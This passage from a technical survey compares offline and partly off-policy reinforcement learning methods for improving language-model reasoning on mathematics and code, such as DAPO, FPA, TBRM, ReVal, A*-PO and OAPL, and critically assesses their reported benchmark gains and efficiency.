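Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced Direct Advantage Policy Optimization (DAPO) in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*. The online variant of GRPO also called DAPO is unrelated.

1. The starting model writes 128 solutions to each training problem. Liu and colleagues keep six, with correct and wrong ones as balanced as possible, and cut them into steps at the line breaks.
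2. The same model writes 16 completions from the end of every step. The share that reaches the right answer is an estimate of the value of that partial solution.
3. A critic learns to predict these shares from the text.
4. The 16 completions also supply up to 16 different next steps from the same point. The critic values the text after each of them, and subtracting the mean of these values gives each next step its advantage Â.
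5. The language model trains on the distinct next steps, minimising the average of ½( Â/β − log(π/π_ref) )².

In the last formula, Â is the advantage of a step under the reference policy, whereas in the soft Bellman equation, which looks similar, β log(π*/π_ref) equals the advantage under the best policy. The critic can estimate Â before the language model changes, so the target stays fixed. In PPO, the critic and the policy learn at the same time, so each one's target keeps changing as the other learns. Liu and colleagues blame this for much of the instability of such methods.

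In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the reference policy chooses between two equally likely steps, succeeding 80% of the time after one and 20% after the other. The advantages are +0.3 and −0.3, so the targets for the log-ratio are +0.6 and −0.6. Meeting both targets would require probabilities of 91% and 27%, which add up to more than 100%. The squared error is smallest when the better step has a probability of 74%, close to the 73% that the soft Bellman equation gives.

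Because Direct Advantage Policy Optimization samples repeatedly from the same point, it gives the better step an advantage of +0.3 even if the trace containing that step later failed. OREO would penalise the step in that trace, which adds noise.

Liu and colleagues prove that the fitted policy is better than the reference policy unless the reference policy is already optimal. The proof assumes exact advantages and training data that give some weight to every possible partial solution and next step, which no real data set does. A success rate estimated from 16 completions is noisy, with a standard error of 0.125 when the rate is near 50%. The critic smooths out some of this noise by learning from many similar points. Liu and colleagues also skip any point where the predicted values of the best and worst next steps differ by less than 0.1.

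They set β to 0.01 or 0.02. At 0.01, the training target changes the relative probability of two steps by a factor of about 22,000 even if their advantages differ by only 0.1. As with OREO, the length of training largely determines how far the model moves towards this target.

The policy update is offline, but generating the data takes a lot of computation. Six solutions to each of 7,500 problems make 45,000 traces. If each trace has ten lines, the procedure needs about 7.2 million completions, on top of the 960,000 initial solutions. A collection of old traces isn't enough by itself, because the procedure also needs a model that can continue from any point in a trace. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the computing requirements are still high.

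Seven models were trained on problems from the MATH training set. The scores below are percentages of problems solved, before and after training. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad problems not used in training.

| Starting model | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Math-Llama | 41.9 → 46.9 | 18.7 → 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.4 → 53.6 | 16.1 → 20.0 |
| OpenO1-Llama-8B | 52.7 → 60.3 | 19.9 → 24.4 |
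| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 82.9 → 84.7 | 45.5 → 47.7 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 74.5 → 75.4 | 34.4 → 37.0 |
| Skywork-O1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 → 79.8 | 43.1 → 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.4 → 84.9 | 39.0 → 41.3 |

The last three models, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, gained less on MATH, between 0.9 and 1.7 points. With 5,000 test problems, the sampling error on a score is a little over half a point. Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, fell from 26.5% to 23.5% on Minerva Math. A second round of training, with the newly trained model as the reference policy and new samples, raised Skywork-Math-Llama from 46.9% to 50.5% on MATH.

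These tables compare each model only with its own starting point, not with rejection sampling, DPO, PPO or GRPO on the same problems. They show that the procedure works, but not that the step-level values are the reason. The Llama models' gains in mathematics may come partly from the critic's knowledge of the subject, because the mathematics critic always started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a much stronger model.

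### Outcome labels alone: PCL-Reasoner-V1.5

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model offline without any critic. Each trace has a label R, which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and training maximises the sum of

R · p̄(trace),

where p̄ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the trace's tokens. There is no reference policy, KL penalty or value at any level. Every token in a trace gets the same weight, R · p̄ divided by the number of tokens, so credit assignment is as coarse as in GRPO.

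The model already had most of its ability before this stage. Lu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 666,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-0528. For the offline stage, they selected 6,068 hard questions, sampled eight answers to each from the fine-tuned model, and had another language model, Qwen3-32B, compare them with the known answers. They dropped questions whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, which GRPO would not learn from either. They also dropped correct answers longer than 48,000 tokens, leaving 14,512 correct and 15,703 wrong answers.

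| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning (PCL-Reasoner-V1) | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| After the offline stage (PCL-Reasoner-V1.5) | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, source of the fine-tuning data | 91.4% | 87.5% |

The offline stage added 5.2 points on AIME 2024 and 1.4 on AIME 2025. Each edition has thirty problems, so going from never solving a problem to always solving it adds 3.3 points. The gain on AIME 2025 is less than half of that and could easily be noise, even though Lu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem. They give no score for Qwen2.5-32B before fine-tuning, so the gain from fine-tuning is unknown. However, the fine-tuned model was already within six points of its teacher on AIME 2024 and within four on AIME 2025.

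The answers also became longer, by 36% on AIME 2024 and 53% on AIME 2025, and accuracy rose most among answers of more than 32,000 tokens. Lu and colleagues interpret this as more extensive and deliberate reasoning. The loss may also have contributed, because it penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. It divides by the number of tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 40,000 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in one of 10,000.

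Lu and colleagues claim that their method is more stable and efficient than GRPO, but they report no GRPO run from the same fine-tuned model and no training times. They support the claim with general arguments, such as the ease of reusing one set of traces to test many settings, and with a table of other developers' models, which were trained on different data. They also concede that offline training can't go far beyond the best traces in the data and is best suited to models that are already strong. Their model's strength came from a teacher in the DeepSeek-R1 line, which owes much of its reasoning ability to online reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence that a simple offline stage can refine a strong model, but little evidence on whether GRPO would have refined it more.

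### Future Policy Approximation and the collapse of offline updates

Oh and colleagues used the same objective as a baseline and found that training with it for too long can make a model's accuracy collapse. In one long run, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, dropped sharply after about 14,000 training steps. They attribute the collapse to *gradient entanglement*. Correct and wrong solutions to a problem share much of their text, including correct intermediate steps, so an update that makes a wrong solution less likely also makes parts of the correct ones less likely.

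This does harm because the pushes in the two directions don't balance. Lowering the probability of an unlikely token takes a larger gradient than raising that of a likely one, and on MATH the gradients from wrong traces were consistently larger than those from correct traces. The probability of correct traces therefore fell during training along with that of wrong ones. Oh and colleagues found that the updates from good and bad responses opposed each other much more strongly on MATH than on film reviews labelled by a single word or on conversations from an assistant.

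The factor p̄ should limit how far training pushes down a wrong trace, since the trace loses weight as it becomes less likely, but the weight falls slowly. For the weight of a 1,000-token trace to halve, the average log-probability of its tokens must fall by log 2, which makes the whole trace about 10³⁰¹ times less likely. By then, training has also made the shared steps much less likely.

Future Policy Approximation (FPA) applies the brake earlier. It estimates where training is taking the model and weights each trace by its probability under that future model. The estimate continues the movement in the logits so far:

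future logits = current logits + λ · (current logits − reference logits).

Suppose a token in a wrong trace competes with one alternative, and training has lowered the token's probability from 0.5 to 0.4. With λ = 2, FPA estimates a future probability of 0.23 and uses it to calculate the trace's weight, so the penalty shrinks before the token's real probability has fallen that far. The gradient still comes from the current model, and setting λ = 0 restores the original objective.

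To check the estimate, Oh and colleagues extrapolated from a model after 5,000 training steps. The KL divergence between this model and the one at 20,000 steps was 12.69, and extrapolating with λ = 2 reduced it to 0.67. Training seems to move the logits in a fairly constant direction, at least in this run.

Across seven mathematics benchmarks, FPA averaged 51.8% on Qwen3-4B-Base, 5.5 points above the original objective and 3.9 above DPO. It beat the original objective by two points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 1.2 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Repeating the Qwen3 experiment with three random seeds gave averages of about 50.9% for FPA, 47.0% for DPO and 46.7% for the original objective, so the improvement on that model didn't depend on one lucky seed.

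FPA depends on handling wrong traces more gently. Applying the future weights only to wrong traces gave an average of 47.9%, 1.6 points above the original objective. When they were applied only to correct traces, the model collapsed to 18.6%, because the correct traces were losing probability and the extrapolation cut their weight further. Halving the penalty for wrong answers did not help. Adding a KL penalty to the original objective raised the average to 48.4%, but that was the strongest of the three settings tried, and an even stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap with FPA further.

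FPA learns no value for steps or prompts, yet it beat the offline version of A*-PO by seven points on Qwen3-4B-Base, so controlling the harm from wrong traces can matter more than estimating the value of the prompt. A step-level value would address the same problem by giving sound steps in failed traces a weight near or above zero. Oh and colleagues did not test one, but they trained on preference pairs that compare individual steps. With these pairs, FPA scored 47.3%, the original objective 44.8% and DPO 44.2%. All three scores were lower than those from training with outcome labels on the model's own solutions. The step-level pairs did not come from the model being trained, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of finer labels from that of less familiar text.

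The FPA paper compares FPA with online training on equal hardware. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same training problems and two H200 GPUs, FPA reached 73% on MATH500 in about three hours, including one hour generating the traces. The online method DAPO took about 17 hours to reach a similar score. This supports the claim of greater efficiency better than anything in the PCL-Reasoner paper, but it covers only one small model, one benchmark and solutions of at most 2,048 tokens. The paper lists a single configuration for each online method, whereas Oh and colleagues searched for good settings for FPA. The comparison also doesn't show which method would eventually score higher.

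### Learning from programs that people wrote

Large collections of scored programming attempts already exist. CodeNet, for example, holds some 14 million submissions to about 4,000 programming problems and records whether each one compiled, ran and passed its tests. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses its Python submissions. People wrote these programs, so they can differ much more from a model's own style than the self-generated traces in the mathematics experiments do.

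Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The reward was +1 for passing all tests, −0.1 for failing a test, −0.5 for running out of time, −0.6 for an error while running and −1 for failing to compile. Training used groups of four submissions to the same problem, with at least one correct and one incorrect program in each. They tried three ways of turning rewards into weights:

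- leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other three submissions;
- GRPO's advantage;
- the exponential of GRPO's advantage, which is always positive, so that the model imitates even failed programs, though less strongly.

All three assign one weight to the whole program. They use no critic and estimate no value for individual lines, although the reward distinguishes kinds of failure.

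The main test was APPS+, a set of problems at three levels of difficulty. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@10 the chance that at least one of ten is. For the 7B model the results, in per cent, were:

| | Introductory, pass@1 | Interview, pass@1 | Competition, pass@1 | Competition, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.5 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.2 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
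| RLOO | 7.0 | 10.3 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| GRPO's advantage | 7.7 | 12.1 | 2.7 | 11.5 |
| Exponential advantage | 7.1 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 10.0 |

GRPO's advantage did best on competition problems, where it raised pass@1 by 1.3 points and pass@10 by 3.3 points, relative gains of 88% and 40% over the base model. Fine-tuning reduced pass@10 on the same problems, which suggests that it made the model's attempts less varied. On introductory problems, fine-tuning was clearly better. On interview problems, the best pass@10 was 30.3%, up from 25.7%, but fine-tuning matched this.

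The 0.5B model's score on interview problems rose only from 0.06% to 0.12% with RLOO's advantage and 0.59% with GRPO's, compared with 1.87% with fine-tuning and 2.15% with the exponential weights. Most of the gain came from imitation, which the exponential weights also provide. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore accounts for most of the small model's improvement on this benchmark, although Wu and colleagues state that offline training is especially useful for small models.

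The base scores are oddly low, too. The 7B model did worse on introductory problems than on interview problems, and the 0.5B model solved 36.2% of MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, but only 0.03% of introductory APPS+ problems. Part of what both models learned may have been how APPS+ programs must read input and print output.

Offline training did not help where the base model was already strong. The 7B model solved 64.4% of MBPP before training and between 64.0% and 64.4% after it, depending on the weights. Each run used one A100 GPU and took less than 30 hours for the 7B model and less than 5 for the smaller one. Wu and colleagues ran no online method, so their results do not show how offline and online training compare in accuracy. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) applies offline reinforcement learning to six code models from three families, also using data from CodeNet.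 After limiting submissions to 20 per problem, it trains on 8,321 programs for 609 problems, a small fraction of the full collection.

When the traces come from the model itself, the improvements are more consistent. FPA raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on three programming benchmarks from 32.0% to 41.6%. The original objective reached 40.8% and DPO 40.3%, so the extrapolation mattered much less than in mathematics. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) comes closest to a comparison with GRPO on code. Its method, OAPL, gathered programs in two offline stages instead of continuously. The paper compares the trained model with DeepCoder, which started from the same 14B model and used a variant of GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems, the OAPL model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder. OAPL used about 200,000 samples and DeepCoder about 650,000.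 Different teams trained the two models, so other differences in training may have affected the results.

### Value learning on code

Offline value learning has hardly been applied to code, and the clearest case is Direct Advantage Policy Optimization. Liu and colleagues trained a separate critic on about 4,000 competition-style problems, with unit tests to verify solutions, then used it to update two 8B models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved on all five benchmarks, including from 72.0% to 75.0% on HumanEval and from 56.9% to 66.1% on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. OpenO1-Llama-8B improved on four and fell from 16.1% to 13.7% on LiveCodeBench. As in mathematics, they compared each updated model only with its starting model.

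Two earlier projects used values in other ways. CodeRL (2022), as Wu and colleagues describe it, generated programs before training and estimated their values with a frozen critic. In *B-Coder*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023) argued that programming is especially suited to value learning, because human solutions are plentiful and unit tests make rewards easy to compute. They learned a Q-function for each token and used the link between logits and Q-values to initialize it from the language model's logits. They also added a loss that pushed the tokens of known correct programs towards the highest Q-value at each position, and replaced the usual Bellman update with a more cautious one. Without these measures, standard Q-learning got steadily worse even on its own training problems. Yu and colleagues report better results than the policy-gradient methods of the time, but they worked with an older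 kind of language model.

Q-SFT (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) also learns Q-values offline, but by a modified form of supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to choose each action as often as it occurs in the data. Q-SFT gives each example a weight w between 0 and 1, equal to an estimate of the action's Q-value, and assigns the remaining weight 1 − w to the other actions. The learned probability of an action is then roughly w times its frequency in the data. For example, an action that occurs 40% of the time and has a value of 0.5 gets a probability of about 0.2, and dividing by 0.4 recovers the value.

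The estimate comes from a Bellman update, which adds the immediate reward to the highest value available at the next state. Q-SFT can therefore combine the good parts of different traces, unlike OREO and DQO at their best settings. At inference, a normally fine-tuned copy of the model proposes actions, and the learned values raise the probability of the better ones. Q-SFT doesn't need a new value network, so it keeps what the model learned in pre-training.

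Hong and colleagues tested Q-SFT on chess, word games, online shopping, household tasks and robot control, mostly with a 345-million-parameter language model. In the shopping simulator WebShop, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.55 for fine-tuning and 0.57 for an earlier offline value method. In ALFWorld, it solved 19% of the cleaning tasks and 18% of the cooling tasks, while fine-tuning solved none of either. They did not test it on a mathematics benchmark. Wu and colleagues suggest Q-learning as a next step for code, but the papers that introduced OREO, DQO and Q-SFT contain no programming results.

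## Value-based methods that still draw fresh samples: TBRM, ReVal and A*-PO

Most direct comparisons between value-based methods and PPO or GRPO involve methods that train on newly generated traces. Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM), ReVal and A*-PO all start from the soft Bellman equation, as OREO and DQO do. They are described in their papers as off-policy or partly offline, but in the published experiments the model being trained kept generating new answers.

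All three methods fit the whole-trace equation from which DPO also follows,

R = V*(prompt) + β log( π*(trace) / π_ref(trace) ),

by squaring the difference between its two sides. They differ from OREO and DQO in how they obtain the soft value of the prompt, V*(prompt). Instead of training a separate network to predict it, TBRM and ReVal read it from the language model's own logits, and A*-PO estimates it by sampling before the policy starts to train.

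### TBRM

Yuan and colleagues treat the logits as Q-values measured in units of β, and count the reference policy's log-probabilities as part of the reward. The soft value at any position is then the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which the model computes anyway when it turns logits into probabilities. With V_θ(prompt) for this quantity at the first token, the loss for one trace is

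( V_θ(prompt) + log( π(trace) / π_ref(trace) ) − R/β )².

In the earlier example with β = 0.5 and a soft value of 0.717, V_θ(prompt) should be 0.717/0.5 = 1.43. A correct trace has R/β = 2, so its loss is zero when the log-ratio is 2 − 1.43 = 0.57, which is the log of the factor of 1.76 found before.

TBRM is based on Bellman residual minimisation, a technique from the 1980s that, applied to a language model, squares the mismatch at every token. Almost all of those terms would contain no reward, so TBRM adds up the mismatches over the whole trace before squaring. It needs no critic or clipping, and one answer per prompt is enough because it doesn't calculate a group mean.

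The price is credit assignment as coarse as GRPO's. Apart from a term that adjusts V_θ(prompt) itself, the gradient gives every token in a trace the same weight, proportional to

R − β log( π(trace) / π_ref(trace) ) − β V_θ(prompt).

The value-based derivation changes little when the current policy has just generated the traces, because the average update with this weight is then the ordinary policy gradient of the KL-penalised objective. The prompt's value serves as a baseline, which affects the noise in the updates but not their average direction. Experiments on fresh traces therefore mainly compare this baseline and penalty with PPO's critic and clipping, or with GRPO's group mean. The soft Bellman equation matters more when the traces come from another policy, because the loss still has the right minimum but the simple policy gradient no longer applies.

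Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 17,400 competition problems with whole-number answers. At each step, the current model answered 128 problems, using at most 2,048 tokens per answer. PPO used one answer per problem, GRPO used four, and TBRM was tested with both one and four, with β = 0.002. All methods trained for the same number of steps. The percentages below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

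| Method | Answers per problem | 1.5B, average | 7B, average | 7B, AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.8 | 25.8 | 10.6 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 | 25.4 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 | 24.1 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 | 28.9 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 | 30.5 |

With equal numbers of answers, TBRM leads in all four averages, by 0.8 to 1.3 points. The differences on single benchmarks are hard to tell from noise. The 7B model's 1.6-point lead over GRPO on AIME24 is about 15 more successes in 960 attempts. On MATH500 the models gave one answer per problem, so each score has a sampling error of nearly two points.

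TBRM didn't beat PPO and GRPO on every benchmark. With one answer per problem, the 7B model scored below PPO on AIME24 and level with it on AIME25 and on AMC23, another school competition. The 1.5B model with four answers per problem scored below GRPO on AIME25 and OlympiadBench. Yuan and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the August 2025 preprint that TBRM "consistently outperforms" PPO and GRPO. In the NeurIPS abstract they wrote "matches or surpasses", which fits the scores better.

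The savings over PPO are clearer. On the 7B model, TBRM with one answer took 22.5% less time per training step than PPO and used a third less GPU memory, since it has no critic to store or train. With four answers, it used about as many computing resources as GRPO. Its one-answer steps were 3.1 times as fast as GRPO's four-answer steps, but the 7B model scored about 1.3 points lower on average. A developer short of computing time may value the faster steps more than the small lead in accuracy.

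### ReVal

Wang and colleagues (not the OREO team) found a flaw in how TBRM starts. If every reward is zero, the best policy under the KL penalty is the reference policy, so training should leave the model unchanged. But a language model's raw logits have an arbitrary overall level, so V_θ(prompt) might be 20 at the start. TBRM's residual would then be 20 for every trace, and the first update would make each trace less likely even though the rewards contain no information.

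ReVal measures the prompt's value relative to the reference model's:

( V_θ(prompt) − V_ref(prompt) + log( π(trace) / π_ref(trace) ) − R/β )².

The two values are equal at the start, so with zero reward the loss is zero and nothing moves.

Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the reference policy isn't the optimal solution of TBRM's loss at zero reward. This seems too strong, because a flexible enough model could remove the offset of 20 by shifting all the logits at the first token equally, which would bring the loss to zero without changing the reference policy. The defect is in where training starts and the path it takes from there. How much the offset matters also depends on β. At TBRM's setting of 0.002, a correct answer contributes 1/0.002 = 500 to the residual, so an offset of 20 is relatively small. At β = 0.02, which ReVal used for one of its two models, a correct answer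 contributes only 50.

Without the offset, a wrong answer with reward 0 has a residual of zero at the start of training, so the loss doesn't push its probability down. Later in training, the loss pulls wrong answers back towards their probability under the reference policy instead of below it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the raw reward with its difference from the group's mean reward, as GRPO does before it divides by the standard deviation. This worked best of the reward schemes they compared, while rewards of +1 and −1 could make performance worse. At least for this model, the value in the logits evidently wasn't a good enough baseline on its own.

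ReVal also resets the reference model to the current policy every 200 steps. Without resets, the 7B model stopped improving after about 200 steps, because the growing log-ratio cancelled more and more of the reward. The resets let the policy move further from the original model, so ReVal's best-performing version no longer optimises the fixed KL-penalised objective from which its loss is derived.

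The clearest practical difference between ReVal and TBRM is ReVal's replay buffer. Each round, the current model generates 1,024 new traces, eight for each of 128 prompts. The buffer holds the 5,120 most recent traces, or five rounds' worth. After each round, ReVal makes two updates, each on 1,024 traces drawn at random from the buffer. A trace stays in the buffer for ten updates and has a one-in-five chance of selection at each, so training uses it twice on average.

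Wang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for 650 rounds each. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | Distilled 1.5B: AIME24 | GPQA | Average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: AIME24 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.8 | 15.8 | 34.7 | 19.0 | 12.8 | 25.7 |
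| GRPO | 29.4 | 28.8 | 43.4 | 34.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| TBRM | 26.9 | 27.3 | 42.3 | 30.8 | 19.9 | 36.9 |
| ReVal | 32.1 | 33.3 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 24.8 | 39.6 |

On the distilled model, ReVal scored 2.7 points higher than GRPO on AIME24 and 4.5 higher on GPQA. Part of the improvement on GPQA may come from learning to give answers in the form the checker expects. Both starting models scored well below 25%, which is what guessing would score on the benchmark's usual four-choice questions. Without GPQA, ReVal's average lead over GRPO shrinks to 1.8 points on the distilled model and 0.7 on the 7B model, where GRPO was ahead on AIME24.

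TBRM trailed GRPO on both models in this test, by 1.1 and 1.5 points on average. Yuan and colleagues had found TBRM ahead by 1.3 points with the same 7B model. The two experiments used different training problems and different numbers of answers per prompt, and in each, the team's own new method scored highest. Together, the results suggest that TBRM and GRPO perform about equally well, and that which one scores higher depends on the settings.

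Wang and colleagues also report that ReVal converges 4.3 times as fast as GRPO on three toy tasks, each with a single training prompt. The starting model solved the hard task in 10% of attempts, the medium one in 40% and the easy one in 68%. On the hard task, ReVal with frequent reuse reached a score of 95 after 9 steps, and GRPO after 33. The setup suggests that a step is one round of generation. If so, ReVal made 72 updates, at eight per round, and GRPO made 33. The speed-up was smallest on the hard task (3.6 times) and largest on the easy one (5.2 times), so these results don't show that reuse helps most where correct answers are rare.

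On the full set of training problems, the saving was much smaller. In a run with only one new answer per prompt, ReVal with eight updates per round needed 470 rounds of generation and a little over 6 hours, compared with 580 rounds and 7.5 hours for GRPO. ReVal also led by 4.8 points on AIME and 4.6 on GPQA in this setting. But with only one answer per prompt, GRPO has no other answers to compare it with. PPO would have been a fairer baseline, but Wang and colleagues did not include it.

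### A*-PO

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, introduced A*-PO, which obtains the prompt's value by sampling. Their starting point is the formula

V*(prompt) = β ln E_ref[ exp(r/β) ],

where the average runs over answers from the reference policy. The left-hand side describes the best policy, which nobody has yet, but the right-hand side needs only answers from the model that training starts with. A developer can therefore generate them all in advance, in parallel and with fast inference software.

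In the first stage, the reference policy generates eight answers to every training problem. Suppose two are correct and β = 0.5. The correct answers contribute exp(2) = 7.39 each and the wrong ones contribute 1 each, so the mean is (2 × 7.39 + 6)/8 = 2.60. The estimated value is 0.5 × ln 2.60 = 0.477. A correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.477 = +0.523, and a wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.477 = −0.477.

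A very large β would lower the estimate to 0.25, the plain success rate. A very small β would raise it to 1, because at least one of the eight answers is correct. If all eight are wrong, the estimate is 0 for any β. Wrong answers to that problem then have an advantage of 0, and a later correct answer would have an advantage of +1.

The second stage is online. The current policy writes one answer per prompt, and training minimises

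( β log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) ) − (r − V̂*) )²,

where V̂* is the stored estimate. Only the baseline comes from fixed data. Like TBRM, A*-PO gives every token in an answer the same weight and learns nothing about the value of individual steps.

Brantley and colleagues used β = 0.5 to estimate the value and β = 0.001 in the regression, so the stored value no longer matches the regression's target policy. For a problem that the reference policy solves 25% of the time, the soft value at β = 0.001 is 0.9986, and the optimal policy makes correct answers four times as likely, raising their probability from 25% to 100%. With the stored value of 0.477, the regression target for a correct answer is instead a log-ratio of 0.523/0.001 = 523, which would make the answer about 10²²⁷ times as likely.

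The mismatch does little harm on fresh traces, because the stored value acts as a baseline, and subtracting any fixed number per prompt leaves the average direction of the first update on a new batch unchanged. On a fixed data set, the same settings would give the model targets that no policy could meet for all correct answers at once. Brantley and colleagues prove a performance guarantee that assumes a single β, so it doesn't cover their experiments exactly. The guarantee also assumes that the reference policy has some minimum chance of solving every training problem. They consider this realistic because they don't expect reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems that it never solves in fifty attempts.

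Another drawback of a stored baseline is that it stays fixed as the policy changes. Once the model solves the example problem 90% of the time, the best simple baseline would be 0.9, but A*-PO still subtracts 0.477. The mean squared advantage is then 0.27 instead of 0.09, which makes the updates noisier than necessary. This may explain why accuracy on MATH500 rose when Brantley and colleagues lowered the first-stage β from infinity towards 1/8 in an ablation. Lowering β raises the baseline above the reference policy's success rate, which suits a policy whose success rate will rise.

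Accuracy also rose with the number of reference answers, levelling off at about eight. If none of the eight answers to a problem is correct, the reference policy may be unable to solve it. Dropping these problems cut training time by 28% on the 3B model without lowering its MATH500 score. Brantley and colleagues did not use this filter in their main comparison.

That comparison trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 7,500 MATH problems, using four H100 processors. REBEL, the extra baseline, fits the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. The times include A*-PO's first stage, and the last column gives the KL divergence from the starting model.

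| 7B model | Training time (hours) | MATH500 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 74.4 | 34.0 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 73.2 | 34.0 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 74.6 | 34.7 | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 76.2 | 34.3 | 0.078 |

A*-PO took just over half as long as PPO or GRPO and stayed closest to the starting model. It also had the best MATH500 score, though it beat GRPO by only 15 problems out of 500. With the 1.5B and 3B models, the MATH500 scores of A*-PO, PPO and GRPO were within one point of each other, and REBEL scored slightly higher than A*-PO on the 3B model. The evidence that A*-PO matches the accuracy of PPO and GRPO in less time is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

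GRPO was at a disadvantage because it had only two answers per prompt, and it learns from a pair only if one answer is correct and the other wrong. For a problem that the model solves 25% of the time, that happens in 37.5% of pairs, whereas 90% of groups of eight would contain both outcomes. More answers would have made each GRPO step slower but more informative, and the comparison doesn't show whether the gain would have outweighed the slowdown. GRPO also made twice as many updates as A*-PO, which probably accounts for part of its larger KL divergence.

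In a further test with longer answers, A*-PO still saved time but lost its advantage in accuracy. Brantley and colleagues trained the distilled 1.5B model on 5,000 problems with a context of 16,384 tokens and tested it on four competition sets. A*-PO took 49 hours, PPO 88 and GRPO 90. The average scores were nearly tied, at 21.6% for A*-PO, 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO. On pass@32, PPO scored 55.0%, A*-PO 50.8% and GRPO 49.2%. PPO's lead over A*-PO is five problems out of 120.

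### OAPL: a generating model that lags behind

Large training systems often generate answers on one set of machines and update the model on another, so the generating copy is usually somewhat out of date. The usual correction is importance sampling, which reweights each token by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* instead introduces OAPL, which uses A*-PO's regression with the generating copy as the reference policy. OAPL estimates each prompt's value from a group of that copy's answers and trains on the same answers. After a set number of updates, it copies the new weights to the generating copy, empties the buffer and repeats the process.

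This change makes the data match the theory again. The lagging copy generated the traces, defines the KL penalty and supplies the value estimate, so the regression applies to those traces without reweighting. However, the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to the original model, because the reference changes at every synchronisation. OAPL also keeps A*-PO's two separate values of β, 1 for the estimate and 0.001 for the regression, so its targets are as unattainable as those of A*-PO. The number and size of the updates must largely determine how far the policy moves between synchronisations.

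The mathematics experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. OAPL updated the copy of the model that generates answers every 50 iterations, while the GRPO baseline used importance sampling and a copy at most one iteration old. Both methods sampled eight answers per prompt. OAPL scored higher than GRPO on three 2025 competition sets at pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10, averaged over three training runs. Its training also remained stable with a lag of 100 iterations.

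GRPO's output became much less varied during training, while OAPL's did not, and OAPL generally kept its advantage with up to 256 attempts per problem. The team tried four combinations of β values for OAPL but lists only one configuration for GRPO. This is still one of the better-controlled comparisons with GRPO, because both methods used the same starting model, problems, optimiser settings and answer length.

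The programming experiment from the previous section went much further off-policy, using two rounds of fixed data. The starting model, a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrote eight programs for every training problem, and the team discarded problems with no correct program. They then trained the model with OAPL for about 400 updates without collecting new data. The resulting model wrote new programs for 4,000 of the problems, and training continued for four passes over those programs. This is much closer to offline training than anything in the TBRM, ReVal or A*-PO experiments.

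Two details weaken the finding that OAPL matched DeepCoder. The team could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, so it compared OAPL with its own lower measurement. It also reported the best of OAPL's four final checkpoints, chosen on the same 279 problems. The threefold reduction in samples is more robust. Some of DeepCoder's samples had a shorter length limit, but counting each of those as half a sample lowers its total only to about 580,000.

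### Soft Policy Optimization and ShiQ

Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mixed fresh and fixed data within one training run in *Soft Policy Optimization*. Their method also estimates the prompt's value in advance, from 800 answers per problem. The value at any later point is this estimate plus the sum of β log(π/π_ref) over the tokens so far, and training fits the value at the end of the trace to the reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition programming problems, once with only fresh programs and once with half of each batch from a fixed collection of correct solutions.

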